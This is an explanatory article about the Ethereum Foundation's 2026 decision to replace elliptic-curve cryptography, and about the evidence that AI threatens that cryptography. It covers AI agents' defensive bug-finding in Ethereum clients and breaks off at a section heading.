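# Why the Ethereum Foundation says AI, not quantum hardware, sets the pace of its cryptographic migration

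## What protects Ethereum today, and in what ways could that protection fail?

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of accounts and balances that thousands of computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Its currency is ether (ETH). The record also holds smart contracts, programs that can own assets and move them according to fixed rules. People have used them to build exchanges, lending markets and digital dollars. Ethereum has run without downtime since 2015, according to the project's web page *A more secure Ethereum*. In February 2026 its ether was worth about $400 billion. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) puts the wider economy that depends on the network at more than $600 billion. Ethereum uses elliptic-curve cryptography to control who may move those assets. In November 2026 the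 Ethereum Foundation made replacing that cryptography the highest priority, calling AI a more urgent danger than quantum computers.

Each computer on the Ethereum network runs a client, one of several independently written programs that follow the same protocol. Some participants also become validators, who lock up 32 ETH as a deposit and sign votes on which blocks of transactions are valid. A new block is due every 12 seconds, and it becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the total deposits have backed it. A validator who signs contradictory votes loses part of the deposit.

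Changing the cryptography takes a hard fork, an upgrade that all clients must adopt at the same moment. The Ethereum Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that has funded research and coordinated development since 2014, can propose a hard fork but cannot impose one. In September 2026, for example, it published grades for every change under consideration for the Hegotá upgrade (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), but these grades are only an opinion. Developers decide what to include at open meetings (the main ones are called All Core Devs), and the people who run the clients then choose whether to install the result. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* states that the foundation "does not set protocol direction".

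The foundation still has considerable influence. In 2016, a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract, and the foundation helped bring about a hard fork that reversed the theft. Some users rejected the change and kept running the old chain, which survives as Ethereum Classic. In 2018, the community rejected a proposal for a similar rescue.

### A secret number and a public point

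Every ordinary account has a key pair. The private key is a secret whole number k, which the owner's wallet picks at random from about 2^256 possibilities. The public key is a point P on an elliptic curve. For this purpose a curve is a very large but finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. Ethereum accounts use the curve secp256k1, whose equation is y² = x³ + 7, with arithmetic that wraps around at a 256-bit prime number much as hours wrap around on a clock. A simple rule combines any two points on the curve into a third, and mathematicians call this addition. Everyone starts from the same published point G. Adding G to itself k times gives the public key:

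P = kG

The number k can have up to 78 digits, so no computer could perform the additions one at a time. Instead, a computer doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds up the ones it needs. For example, 100G is 64G + 32G + 4G. Even the largest k needs only about 500 steps, which take a fraction of a second.

Finding k from G and P is called the discrete logarithm problem. Doubling doesn't help, because P carries no visible trace of which doublings produced it, and kG jumps around the curve in no apparent order each time k increases by one. Trying every k would take up to 2^256 attempts. The best known method that works on every curve takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, or about 2^128 operations for a 256-bit curve.

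A scheme has n bits of security if the fastest known attack takes about 2^n operations. A 256-bit curve offers about 128 bits, so a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten trillion years to break it. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work. An advance that removed 28 bits would make the attack about 270 million times faster, but the same machine would still need around 40,000 years.

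Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. The 128-bit figure is based on the best general attack published in the four decades since mathematicians proposed elliptic curves for cryptography, and a better attack would lower it.

### Accounts, and the cover that a hash gives them

Ordinary Ethereum accounts authorize transactions with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. The owner signs with a private key, k, and anyone can check the signature against the public key, P, without learning k. An attacker who recovered k could sign whatever the owner could, and clients could not distinguish the attacker's signatures from the owner's. Banks have other safeguards and can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but on a blockchain, as Babbush and colleagues note, one forged signature can be enough for an irreversible theft.

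Some of these keys control far more than their own account's balance. The companies behind stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) administer their contracts through ordinary Ethereum accounts, and so do the operators of many bridges, which hold assets on one blockchain and issue equivalents on another. An attacker could use an issuer's key to mint unbacked tokens, or a bridge's keys to take all the assets it holds. Babbush and colleagues count about $200 billion of stablecoins and other tokenized assets in contracts controlled by such keys.

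An attacker has to know the public key P before trying to recover the private key k, and for some accounts P is still hidden because the address reveals only part of its hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length. Hash functions are also one-way, or as *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* puts it, "you cannot easily deduce an input from an output". Ethereum has used the hash function Keccak-256 since launch, and an account's address is the last 160 bits of the Keccak-256 hash of its public key. Someone who has only ever received ether at an address has therefore not revealed the public key.

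That protection lasts until the account's first outgoing transaction, when the signature reveals the full public key and the blockchain records it permanently. Using the same key on another blockchain also exposes it. The owner can't assign a new key to an old address, because the address is derived from the key, so the only remedy under ECDSA is to move everything to a new account. Ethereum users rarely do that and tend to keep one account for years. Babbush and colleagues found that, among the 1,000 largest accounts, those with exposed keys held about 20.5 million ETH.

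*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, another page on the project's website, says unexposed accounts have "some additional protection". That seems fair, since the owner has to reveal the account's public key to spend from it. An attacker would then have to find the private key and get a forged transaction accepted before the owner's goes through. Most transactions go through in less than a minute, which Babbush and colleagues think is too short for the first quantum computers to do this. No one knows how long an attack by some future method on ordinary computers would take.

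### Validators and rollup data

Validators sign their votes with a different scheme, BLS (Boneh-Lynn-Shacham), on a curve called BLS12-381. This curve has an operation that secp256k1 lacks, called a pairing, which allows software to merge many signatures into one and check them together. Ethereum needs this because validators produce thousands of signatures a second, and BLS compresses tens of thousands of them into a few dozen. Each validator's public key is in an open registry from the day the validator joins, so no hash hides it.

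The damage from stolen validator keys would depend on how many the attacker had. Babbush and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Share of validators under the attacker's control | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Less than one third | Sign contradictory votes in the victims' names, so that they lose deposits and their place in the network |
| More than one third | Stop new blocks from becoming final |
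| More than half | Choose which version of the chain grows, and undo recent blocks |
| More than two thirds | Make contradictory versions of the chain final |

The protocol has no rule for recovering from the last of these, so people would have to agree among themselves on the last good block and restart from there. Getting that far would take an attacker a lot of work, since Ethereum has about a million validators, each with its own key. But a few big operators manage a large part of the stake (the staking service Lido accounts for about a fifth), and an attacker could make the job easier by going after their key-management systems instead. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team still ranks validator keys last among the four groups of keys it worries about, and user accounts first, because validator keys affect the running of the network but do not directly hold assets.

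Elliptic curves also protect the data of rollups, which are separate networks that process transactions cheaply in bulk and then post the data to Ethereum so that anyone can reconstruct the rollup's accounts. Having every validator download all of it would be wasteful, so Ethereum attaches a KZG (Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg) commitment, a short elliptic-curve fingerprint against which a validator can check small random samples.

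Unusually, KZG's security depends on a single secret number that nobody should know. Many volunteers created it jointly in a public ceremony, each adding some randomness and then destroying their contribution. The ceremony produced a public list of curve points that conceal the number as a public key conceals a private key. Anyone who recovered the number by solving one discrete logarithm could convince validators that rollup data was available when it was not, stall the rollups and demand a ransom. They could repeat the attack on an ordinary computer until Ethereum replaced the setup.

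*Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* describes this setup as secure even against quantum computers, provided that one volunteer was honest. Babbush and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger. If an honest volunteer destroys their contribution, nobody can reassemble the secret from its pieces. But the published points still determine the secret, so an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover it without the pieces.

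Many rollups also depend on elliptic curves for their SNARKs, short proofs that a computation was done correctly. The rollups use these to prove to Ethereum that a batch of transactions followed the rules. An attacker who forged a proof could get Ethereum to accept a batch that stole assets or created money from nothing.

### How the protection could fail

Cryptographers have prepared longest for the threat of a quantum computer. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently. In outline, the machine evaluates a function of G and P over a vast number of inputs at once, in superposition, and uses interference to bring out a repeating pattern that reveals k. Longer keys offer little defence. Moving from a 256-bit curve to a 1,024-bit one would increase the work needed for the best general attack on ordinary computers from 2^128 operations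 to 2^512, but Babbush and colleagues estimate that Shor's algorithm would take only about 64 times as long. No existing quantum computer is anywhere near large and reliable enough to run the algorithm against Ethereum's keys, and forecasts of when one will be vary by many years.

Hash functions resist quantum computers much better because they lack the algebraic structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. An attacker would instead use Grover's algorithm, a general search procedure that at best halves the number of bits of security. In *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a discussion on Ethereum's research forum, one participant calculates that this would reduce the work of finding a key to match a given address from 2^160 steps to 2^80. Quantum operations are slow, however, and a single machine that tried a million candidates a second would still need longer than the age of the universe. Another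 participant argues that in practice Grover's algorithm is hardly better than classical search.

A person or an AI system might find a new mathematical method for recovering k on ordinary computers in far fewer than 2^128 operations. This would break the same assumption that Shor's algorithm breaks, with the same consequences for accounts, validators and rollups. A more limited method might lower the security level by a few bits and leave the keys safe in practice, or it might work on one kind of curve and fail on another. In the 1990s, for example, mathematicians found fast attacks on certain special families of curves, which designers have avoided ever since. Because secp256k1 and BLS12-381 differ in structure, a weakness in one would not automatically apply to the other.

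Software can also fail even if the mathematics is sound. A client might accept an invalid signature, or a wallet might choose the nonce k predictably, and an attacker could exploit either without solving a discrete logarithm. The theft from The DAO exploited a mistake in the contract's code and broke no key. Ethereum has some protection against client bugs because independent teams write the clients, so a mistake in one is probably absent from the others. That protection weakens if too many validators run the same client, because a bug in a client used by more than two thirds of the stake could make an invalid block final.

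Bugs and broken mathematical assumptions need different remedies. Developers can often patch a bug within days because only the code is wrong, not the design. If the discrete logarithm problem became easy, no patch would restore ECDSA, BLS or KZG, and hundreds of millions of accounts would have to move to a different scheme. Replacing elliptic curves with hash-based schemes would address that danger whether it came from a quantum computer or from new mathematics. It would not fix bugs and might add some, since the foundation's post-quantum team counts mistakes in immature libraries among the risks of switching too early. Evidence that AI is good at finding bugs is therefore a reason to write and check code differently, but showing that the curves themselves are in danger would take separate evidence about mathematics.

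## What did the foundation say in November 2026, and what had it said before?

On 23 November 2026 the Ethereum Foundation published a blog post by Kev Wedderburn titled "PQAI #0: Preparing Ethereum for a post-quantum, post-AI world". PQAI, short for post-quantum and post-AI, is the foundation's name for both its effort to replace Ethereum's cryptography and the series of posts that this one opened. Cryptographers have long used "post-quantum" for schemes designed to resist quantum computers. "Post-AI" is a newer term from the Ethereum community for designs and code meant to withstand AI that is good at mathematics and at finding bugs.

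The foundation's main claim was that AI is a more urgent risk to Ethereum than quantum computers, meaning that AI could threaten its cryptography sooner. A method for breaking that cryptography with a quantum computer already exists, but no machine can run it yet. It is uncertain whether AI can find a comparable method for ordinary computers, and there may not be one. If AI did find one, an attacker would not have to wait for new hardware.

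The foundation pointed to AI systems that find vulnerabilities in software in everyday use and to the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Both examples appear in Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which the news site's software wrote from the foundation's post. According to Basis Desk, these advances led researchers to expect Ethereum's cryptography to become obsolete sooner. Only the proof bears on that expectation, because a bug in Ethereum client software doesn't weaken the elliptic curves used in its cryptography.

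The foundation therefore made hardening the protocol its highest priority. Most of that work is replacing elliptic curves with hash-based schemes in validators' signatures, users' accounts and the commitments to rollup data. Ethereum already relies on hash functions, so the developers see these schemes as a way to avoid trusting a new and less familiar mathematical assumption.

The foundation expects the work to be harder than the Merge, the September 2022 upgrade in which validators replaced miners in deciding on new blocks. Developers had started the validators' chain in December 2020 and ran it alongside the old system for almost two years before combining them. The Merge didn't change accounts or their signatures, and people who only held ether didn't have to do anything. Changing the signature scheme affects more of the system, and Basis Desk says developers will have to rework parts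 including staking pools, smart contracts, wallets that require several people's signatures and the tools built around BLS. Hash-based signatures are also larger than elliptic-curve ones, so developers need to check that people who run validators on home computers can still keep up. They have begun the specifications and are testing a first trial network for the validators' part of the protocol.

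The foundation doubled its protocol security team to manage the risks of moving quickly. It also wanted developers to put off other features and to use the remaining All Core Devs meetings of 2026 to decide which ones to drop from the coming hard forks. A formal review of the timeline would follow in January. To free developers' time, a group called Ethlabs had already withdrawn its Quick Slots proposal.

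All of this is the foundation's official position, though the foundation controls only some of it. It can enlarge its own team and rank its own work, but the hard forks still need the developers' agreement, so Basis Desk labels the change "Proposed". The ranking of AI above quantum computers is a judgement about the future, and client developers can reject it even if they agree that the curves should be removed.

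### Preparing for a quantum computer

The foundation had been working towards the same replacement for years, but it had cited quantum hardware as the reason. Justin Drake, one of its researchers, told of the work's origins in remarks quoted by ForkLog, tracing it to a talk on quantum security at the 2019 StarkWare Sessions conference. He added that post-quantum cryptography had been central to lean Ethereum, a proposed redesign of the protocol, since 2024.

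In July 2025 Drake told the podcast Bankless that he no longer saw post-quantum cryptography as a hurdle but "more as an opportunity". He said Ethereum could become the first global financial system safe from quantum computers, ahead of Bitcoin and conventional finance, and he expected that to attract users. This was one researcher's opinion, and he expressed little alarm.

On 23 January 2026 Drake announced on X that the foundation had formed a post-quantum team under Thomas Coratger, a cryptographic engineer. The team included contributors to leanVM, software that the foundation regards as central to its quantum-resistant design. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) adds that, starting in February, developers would meet every two weeks to discuss post-quantum transactions, including new account designs and ways of combining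 signatures. Drake posted from his personal account, but the announcement counts as official because it concerned a decision by the foundation's leadership. How high a priority the leadership had set is less clear from the coverage, since The Quantum Insider uses "top" in its headline and "core" in its text, while ForkLog uses "key".

The press also added some urgency. In January, DL News reported on the new team under the headline *Ethereum Foundation heightens focus on looming quantum threat*. The article also covered the concern of Vitalik Buterin, an Ethereum co-founder whose opinions developers follow closely, that quantum computers will be able to break the blockchain's cryptography. In March, the Ethereum Foundation wrote on the post-quantum team's new website, *Post-Quantum Ethereum*, "We do not believe a cryptographically relevant quantum computer is imminent." The term means a quantum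 computer large and reliable enough to break elliptic-curve keys in use.

The foundation wanted to start anyway because the work would take so long. If a migration takes five years and the computer arrives in six, developers who wait two years will finish too late. The foundation expected to need years for coordination, engineering and formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program or design meets its specification. *Ethereum Foundation-backed team outlines post-quantum security roadmap to 2029*, a short BingX item about the launch, says that the threat is not imminent and that the migration will be slow.

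The Ethereum project's website was even more reassuring. *A more secure Ethereum* describes preparations as "years ahead of any credible quantum threat", and *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* says that readers' funds are safe today and that wallet software will guide them through a later migration. Both pages present a quantum computer as the danger to prepare for.

By September, the foundation's Protocol cluster, the group of teams that works on Ethereum's core, had announced in *EF Protocol* (2026) that it aimed to make the network quantum-resistant by December 2029. About 60 researchers and engineers had helped settle the priorities. They chose the date on the assumption that Q-day, when a quantum computer can first break keys in use, could come as early as 2030. They called that assumption "deliberately aggressive", since most credible estimates put Q-day later and it might never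 come.

The cluster gave several reasons for committing on such uncertain grounds, none of which involved AI. Nobody can control when Q-day comes, so developers who waited for certainty might wait too long. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had independently chosen 2029 for their own migrations. Moving early would also show that Ethereum intends to last for centuries, which is similar to Drake's argument about opportunity. The cluster admitted that Ethereum's developers usually distrust all-in bets, and said it was making one on purpose. It would treat the deadline as non-negotiable until January 2027, then reassess quantum progress with outside experts.

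The cluster also published its order of priorities, as it stood in the second quarter of 2026 and as it would stand after Glamsterdam, the upgrade then nearing release:

| Rank | Second quarter of 2026 | After Glamsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the live network safe | Unchanged |
| 1 | Ship Glamsterdam and the next upgrade, Hegotá, safely and on time | Ship the essential parts of Hegotá and the two upgrades after it, leading to a minimum level of post-quantum protection |
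| 2 | Keep people available for the upgrade after Hegotá | Keep people available for two later upgrades, and speed up the rest of the post-quantum work |
| 3 | Maintain research in five long-term areas, including post-quantum cryptography | Maintain research in the other four areas |

For months after Drake announced a strategic priority, post-quantum cryptography was still in the bottom row of the table, as one of five long-term research areas. The two may be consistent, because the table ranks the cluster's work on upgrades and the foundation does other things as well. But the low ranking raises the question of what other work a "top priority" displaces. The big move up came in September, when post-quantum work was placed just below the safety of the live network, and the cluster gave Q-day as the only reason.

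### From September to November

In October Buterin gave a different reason for concern, warning that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets, blockchains and encrypted communications (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). The warning was not specific to Ethereum, and it was his personal opinion. The foundation's published plan was still the one from September, which based its deadline on Q-day.

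Researchers and client developers then met in Mumbai in early November at Devcon, the main conference for Ethereum developers. According to Basis Desk, they agreed to speed up work on the network's defences. The agreement did not bind client teams, but it suggests that the foundation had some support outside its own staff when it published PQAI #0 later that month.

Much of what the foundation announced in that post was already in the September roadmap. The Protocol cluster had planned to protect validators, accounts and rollup data, and had put that work near the top of its list. In September it also still wanted to begin work on private transactions in Hegotá and to continue its research in four other areas. In November the foundation added the emphasis on AI and asked developers to look for features they could postpone.

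It is less clear that AI now sets the pace of the migration. Basis Desk comes closest to that claim in a software-generated comment published with the news, which says that progress in AI has "altered timelines". The same comment says the foundation previously monitored quantum risks as a long-term issue, which understates a year in which it formed a dedicated team and adopted a deadline. The deadline had not moved. Basis Desk gives the foundation's internal target as 2029, subject to the January review. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026), published two days after the post, gives the same target. The foundation had chosen that year when the only danger it mentioned was a quantum computer.

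"AI sets the pace" is therefore best read as an interpretation of the announcement. As of 23 November, AI had changed the foundation's reasons and its order of work, but not the official target date. The interpretation has some basis, because developers who drop other features can work faster on the ones that remain. They may need to, since the Protocol cluster had already warned that shipping one upgrade after another would not meet the 2029 target. The January review might also bring the date forward. In September the cluster had planned to use that month to reassess progress in quantum computing, and after PQAI #0 it would be strange to leave AI out.

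### Official positions and personal opinions

Individual researchers have gone further than the foundation. Drake proposed December 2028 as the target, a year ahead of the official one. On 1 December EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* reported Drake's view that a new attack on the cryptography of Bitcoin and Ethereum, one that would run on ordinary computers, could appear in 2027 or 2028. The headline uses "as Early as 2027", the earlier year in Drake's range, and omits the condition that AI must first improve the mathematics.

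Drake's view has changed a great deal since July 2025, when he described an opportunity. His December forecast was his own, so it doesn't show that the foundation expects an attack in 2027. In January, by contrast, he was announcing a decision that the foundation's leadership had made. Readers can easily confuse the two when a news report identifies him only as an "Ethereum Foundation researcher".

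The foundation's blog also includes recommendations that developers have yet to adopt. On 24 November, in "PQAI #1", foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 as the hash function for the new cryptography. Danga writes in the headline that the researchers "pick" the function, but more accurately describes it in the text as a recommendation.

On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers using unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods. The foundation responded the next day by warning people to treat BN254, another elliptic curve, as insecure. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between the sender and recipient of a payment, depends on that curve, and the foundation advised its users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation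 says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation said today's computers could attack the system but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe.

On the same day, Buterin wrote on X that BLS12-381, the curve that validators use, had been comfortably safe but was now "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". Halvorsen (2026) notes that Buterin was relying on "whisper networks", or unverified rumours. Buterin also said that developers had reworked Ethereum's roadmap towards hash-based cryptography.

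Buterin's remark does not conflict with what the foundation said about ordinary wallets, because their signatures use secp256k1. It is harder to reconcile with the foundation's assurance about the blockchain, whose validators sign with BLS12-381. Perhaps the foundation meant that nobody could attack the network at present, while Buterin was describing the remaining safety margin. Until someone publishes evidence about BLS12-381, the foundation's statement remains its official position, and Buterin's remark should be read as an informed person's interpretation of rumours.

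## What is the evidence that AI finds bugs in software like Ethereum's?

In PQAI #0, the foundation cited AI systems that find vulnerabilities in everyday software as one of its reasons for alarm, but the coverage doesn't specify which findings it meant. Basis Desk refers to "automated vulnerability discovery in production codebases" and names no bug, product or AI model. In *The triage is the product*, an earlier post on the foundation's blog from July 2026, Baxevanis (2026) described how the foundation's protocol security team had searched Ethereum's software with AI agents, which are models that can run tools and work through long tasks largely by themselves. Baxevanis also credited Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare with similar work, so the foundation was probably thinking of results from several organizations, including itself.

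### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The best-known of these results came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that it withheld it from the public. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Their head start lasted only until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

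Hacking takes two skills. One is finding a flaw, meaning something a program does that it shouldn't. The other is exploiting that flaw to make the program do something harmful under real conditions.

Other AI systems were already finding serious flaws before Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reproduces an account by the developers of one such system, which found twelve bugs in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the internet uses for encrypted connections. Engineers had tested the library with automatically generated inputs for millions of hours of processor time, and teams including Google's had audited it for over two decades. Yet three of the bugs had been there since 1998–2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from a predecessor. The US standards agency NIST rated one bug's severity at 9.8 out of 10. OpenSSL's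 official release included the AI system's proposed patches for five of the bugs.

This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because so many people had already searched the same code and OpenSSL's maintainers had to agree that the bugs were real. But the count of twelve bugs doesn't show how many false alarms people had to reject, which can matter just as much to a small team.

There is also some disagreement about what limits this kind of search. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, thinks the model's intelligence eventually becomes the limit, because repeated runs of the same model on the same code stop finding anything new. He therefore rejects a popular comparison with proof of work, the system in which Bitcoin miners compete by guessing solutions to hash puzzles. Enough guesses are certain to solve a hash puzzle eventually, so whoever buys more computing power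 wins. If antirez is right about bug finding, attackers with weaker models can't catch up just by spending more, and giving defenders the best model first helps even if the head start is only a few months.

I would be wary of ranking models on a single scale, though.

 

Baxevanis cites tests by the researcher Stanislav Fort in which a model could work out a complete exploit on one codebase but fail at basic reasoning about data on another. A weaker model may therefore catch a bug a stronger one misses.

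### The foundation's own agents

The foundation's security team runs many agents on one target at once, without a central program to assign the work. Each agent records what it is about to examine in the shared code repository, where the others can see it. The team took this method from an Anthropic project in which a group of agents wrote a C compiler.

Some agents study the parts of a program that an outsider can reach and write precise hypotheses about how they might fail. Others take one hypothesis each, trace the code and try to produce the failure. Agents also review what the team has accepted and rejected, then suggest where to look next to avoid repeating work. Every candidate bug goes through an independent check before a person makes the final decision.

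The team's most important rule is that a candidate doesn't count as a finding until it has a reproducer, a self-contained program that triggers the failure in the real code and works for someone who didn't write it. The team needs this rule because agents write up false findings as fluently and confidently as true ones. Even a working reproducer can mislead, and Baxevanis lists some ways this happens:

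- The crash occurs only in a debug build, a version compiled with extra checks for developers, and never in the version that people run.
- The reproducer gives a function a value that no real input could produce, because earlier code would have rejected it.
- In formal verification, the agent proves a statement that is true whatever the code does.

For each remaining candidate, the team asks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration, and how the cost of an attack compares with the harm to the network. It also keeps a list of known issues, because without one the agents repeatedly rediscover and report the same closed bug.

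Baxevanis writes that most candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs* shortens this to "most are false positives", which is slightly too harsh, since a duplicate can be a real bug. Baxevanis chose not to publish the team's acceptance rates, arguing that they would reflect the target more than the method. Almost no candidates survive in mature, heavily audited code, while more do in less explored code.

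The closest figure to a success rate in the post comes from Anthropic. One of its agents produced roughly a thousand candidate bug reports on Python software, and about 86% of those in the top tier were valid. But Anthropic had selected that tier through ranking and expert review, so the rate for all thousand could be far lower.

A made-up example shows why checking became the bottleneck. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate bugs, 10 of them real, and an engineer needs an hour to judge each one. Finding the 10 real bugs would take 1,000 hours. An automatic test that keeps all the real bugs and rejects 95% of the false ones would leave about 60 candidates, or 60 hours of work. Doubling the number of candidates would double the work. Better agents help only if they produce a higher proportion of real bugs, or better proof.

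Skill at exploiting flaws therefore also helps defenders. A model with that skill should also be good at writing reproducers, and a sound reproducer saves the people checking it a lot of time. The same skill makes the model more dangerous when an attacker uses it.

According to Baxevanis, the agents are good at comparing code with its specification but bad at finding bugs that arise when individually valid steps happen in the wrong order. These are the most expensive bugs. The weakness matters for a blockchain because the result of a transaction can depend on everything that came before it. The team therefore has agents suggest sequences of steps and runs them with conventional test software.

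### What they have found in Ethereum

By July the team had made one of its bugs public, after developers had fixed it. The bug was in gossipsub, part of the libp2p networking library that Ethereum's clients use to pass messages to each other. An attacker could crash the software remotely, and Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a real validator bug* explains that a validator could then be offline until its operator restarted it. The crash would not give the attacker anyone's keys or ether.

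The security company Octane found a potentially more damaging bug in Nethermind, a client that nearly 40% of validators use. DL News reports that an attacker could have caused those validators to miss blocks, and that Nethermind fixed the bug before anyone exploited it. Octane's chief executive, Giovanni Vignone, said AI had made several stages of vulnerability research ten times faster. Octane sells an AI tool for this purpose, so his figure deserves some caution, but Nethermind's fix is evidence that the bug was real.

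Developers also used AI agents in October to help test the Glamsterdam upgrade. Defenders have the clearest advantage before release, because the new code isn't yet protecting anyone's money and a bug takes them only time to fix.

These public cases are few, and they probably understate what AI has found, because teams disclose bugs only after fixing them and attackers keep theirs secret. None of them involves AI finding a way to steal ether through a flaw in a client.

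Consensys, which develops the Ethereum clients Teku and Besu, expects about 100 vulnerability reports on Teku in a typical year. Its protocol lead, Kanchan Kaur, wrote in November that the number had risen sharply as AI got better at finding flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). The article doesn't give the new number.

The number of bug reports can be much larger than the number of confirmed bugs. Before the Pectra upgrade of 2025, the foundation sponsored a contest in which researchers competed for a share of $2 million by finding flaws in several Ethereum programs. For Teku, Cantina's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade* lists one medium-risk finding and two informational ones. The contest ran for a limited time, so its results aren't directly comparable with a year of reports, but they suggest that serious bugs in Teku are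 rare. The rise in reports might mean that AI is uncovering many more bugs or that more people are submitting plausible but mistaken reports, and it is impossible to tell which without the number of confirmed bugs.

Either way, engineers have to read the reports, and the same engineers review code, run tests and release upgrades. Consensys sees the combined workload as a possible source of mistakes, and a hurried migration would add to that workload. The foundation seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since Unlock Blockchain reports that the foundation began hiring for protocol security after its experiments with agents.

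### Why Ethereum runs several clients

Ethereum's clients are open source, so attackers can search the same code with the same tools. They need only one exploitable bug, while defenders have to find and fix as many as they can, then wait for operators to install the new version. Until then, Ethereum's main protection is that its validators do not all run the same software.

Each validator needs two programs: an execution client, such as Nethermind or Besu, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, such as Teku, Prysm or Lighthouse, which handles votes on blocks. Because independent teams write them, often in different programming languages, they rarely share a bug. How much damage a bug does depends on what it is and how many validators run the faulty client, weighted by their deposits:

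| Share of deposits on the faulty client | The bug makes it crash | The bug makes it accept an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The remaining validators continue to make blocks final | The remaining validators reject the block and make the correct chain final |
| Between one third and two thirds | New blocks stop becoming final | The network splits, and at first neither side can make its version final |
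| More than two thirds | New blocks stop becoming final, and most validators miss their turn to produce one | The invalid block can become final |

The thresholds follow from the two-thirds rule for finality. After a crash, the protocol can recover by gradually reducing the deposits of validators who have stopped voting, until those still online hold two thirds of what is left. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, calls this a safety valve, but points out that it can't repair a chain that has already finalized an invalid block. Validators who backed that block would also struggle to switch sides, because the protocol penalizes contradictory votes.

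In 2020, a bug in the Prysm client took 70% of the validators on Medalla, an Ethereum test network, offline within hours, according to Chainscore Labs. The incident showed Ethereum's developers the danger of relying on one client. The main network has since become more balanced. Chainscore Labs later put Prysm's share at 35%, Lighthouse's at 33% and Teku's at 20%. Those figures are old, but with shares like these, no client could finalize an invalid block by itself, although a crash in the largest could still stop finality.

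Nethermind's share is also above that lower threshold. If the bug Octane found had stopped all Nethermind validators from voting, the remaining validators would have held only about 60% of deposits, less than the two thirds needed. This assumes that deposits were split among clients in the same proportions as validators. DL News mentions only missed blocks, so the bug may not have stopped validators from voting.

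Clients can also fail together because their teams use some of the same libraries and all work from one specification. The gossipsub bug shows that an error in shared networking code can affect every client that includes it. A mistake in the specification would reach every client that followed it.

AI could also weaken the protection by making it easier to attack several clients at once. Two clients are very unlikely to fail on the same day if their bugs come to light by accident, but an attacker who searches every client deliberately could save up a flaw in each and choose when to use them. That used to take several teams' worth of expertise, and AI bug-finding reduces the expertise needed. It also makes it easier for defenders to find those flaws first, and the public evidence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

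### Bugs in cryptographic code

Some of the bugs that AI has found are in cryptographic software, but they are not evidence against the cryptography itself. In *AI meets Cryptography 2* (July 2026), Chaliasos and Pham reported a critical bug in OpenVM, software that produces proofs that a program ran correctly. Their firm's AI auditor found that a library supplied with OpenVM did not properly check pairings, the operation behind Ethereum's merged validator signatures. The bug let a dishonest user pass off any false pairing equation as true.

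The bug arose because the library left out part of a check, not because of a flaw in the mathematics of pairings. OpenVM's developers fixed the bug in version 1.6.0. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, so the bug affected only programs that used the library. Human researchers confirmed the finding and worked out its consequences, but the AI's report was detailed enough that a quick look persuaded them to contact OpenVM.

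An earlier post in ZK/SEC Quarterly, the firm's blog, explains that its researchers run such experiments partly to learn where language models reason well about cryptography and what they miss. Reading cryptographic code closely takes some mathematical understanding, but checking whether a program follows a known rule is much easier than discovering a new way to compute discrete logarithms, which mathematicians have sought for decades.

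EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) describes a proposal, published before the foundation's announcement, in which Ethlabs separates two dangers from AI. One is faster cryptanalysis, the search for mathematical weaknesses in a scheme, and the other is weak software. The evidence about bugs supports the foundation's decision to enlarge its security team, but it is not evidence about the strength of secp256k1 or BLS12-381.

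Having several clients doesn't protect Ethereum if the mathematics behind its signatures fails, because even correctly working clients would all accept a signature made with a stolen key.

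## What is the evidence that AI can advance the relevant mathematics?

According to Basis Desk, the foundation's mathematical example in PQAI #0 was the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then three days old. The agreement in Mumbai to speed up the work predated the proof, so the proof can't be what first persuaded developers. The proof also has little to do with elliptic curves. AI results from October are more relevant, because they showed that several problems were easier than experts had believed for decades.

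### The Riemann hypothesis

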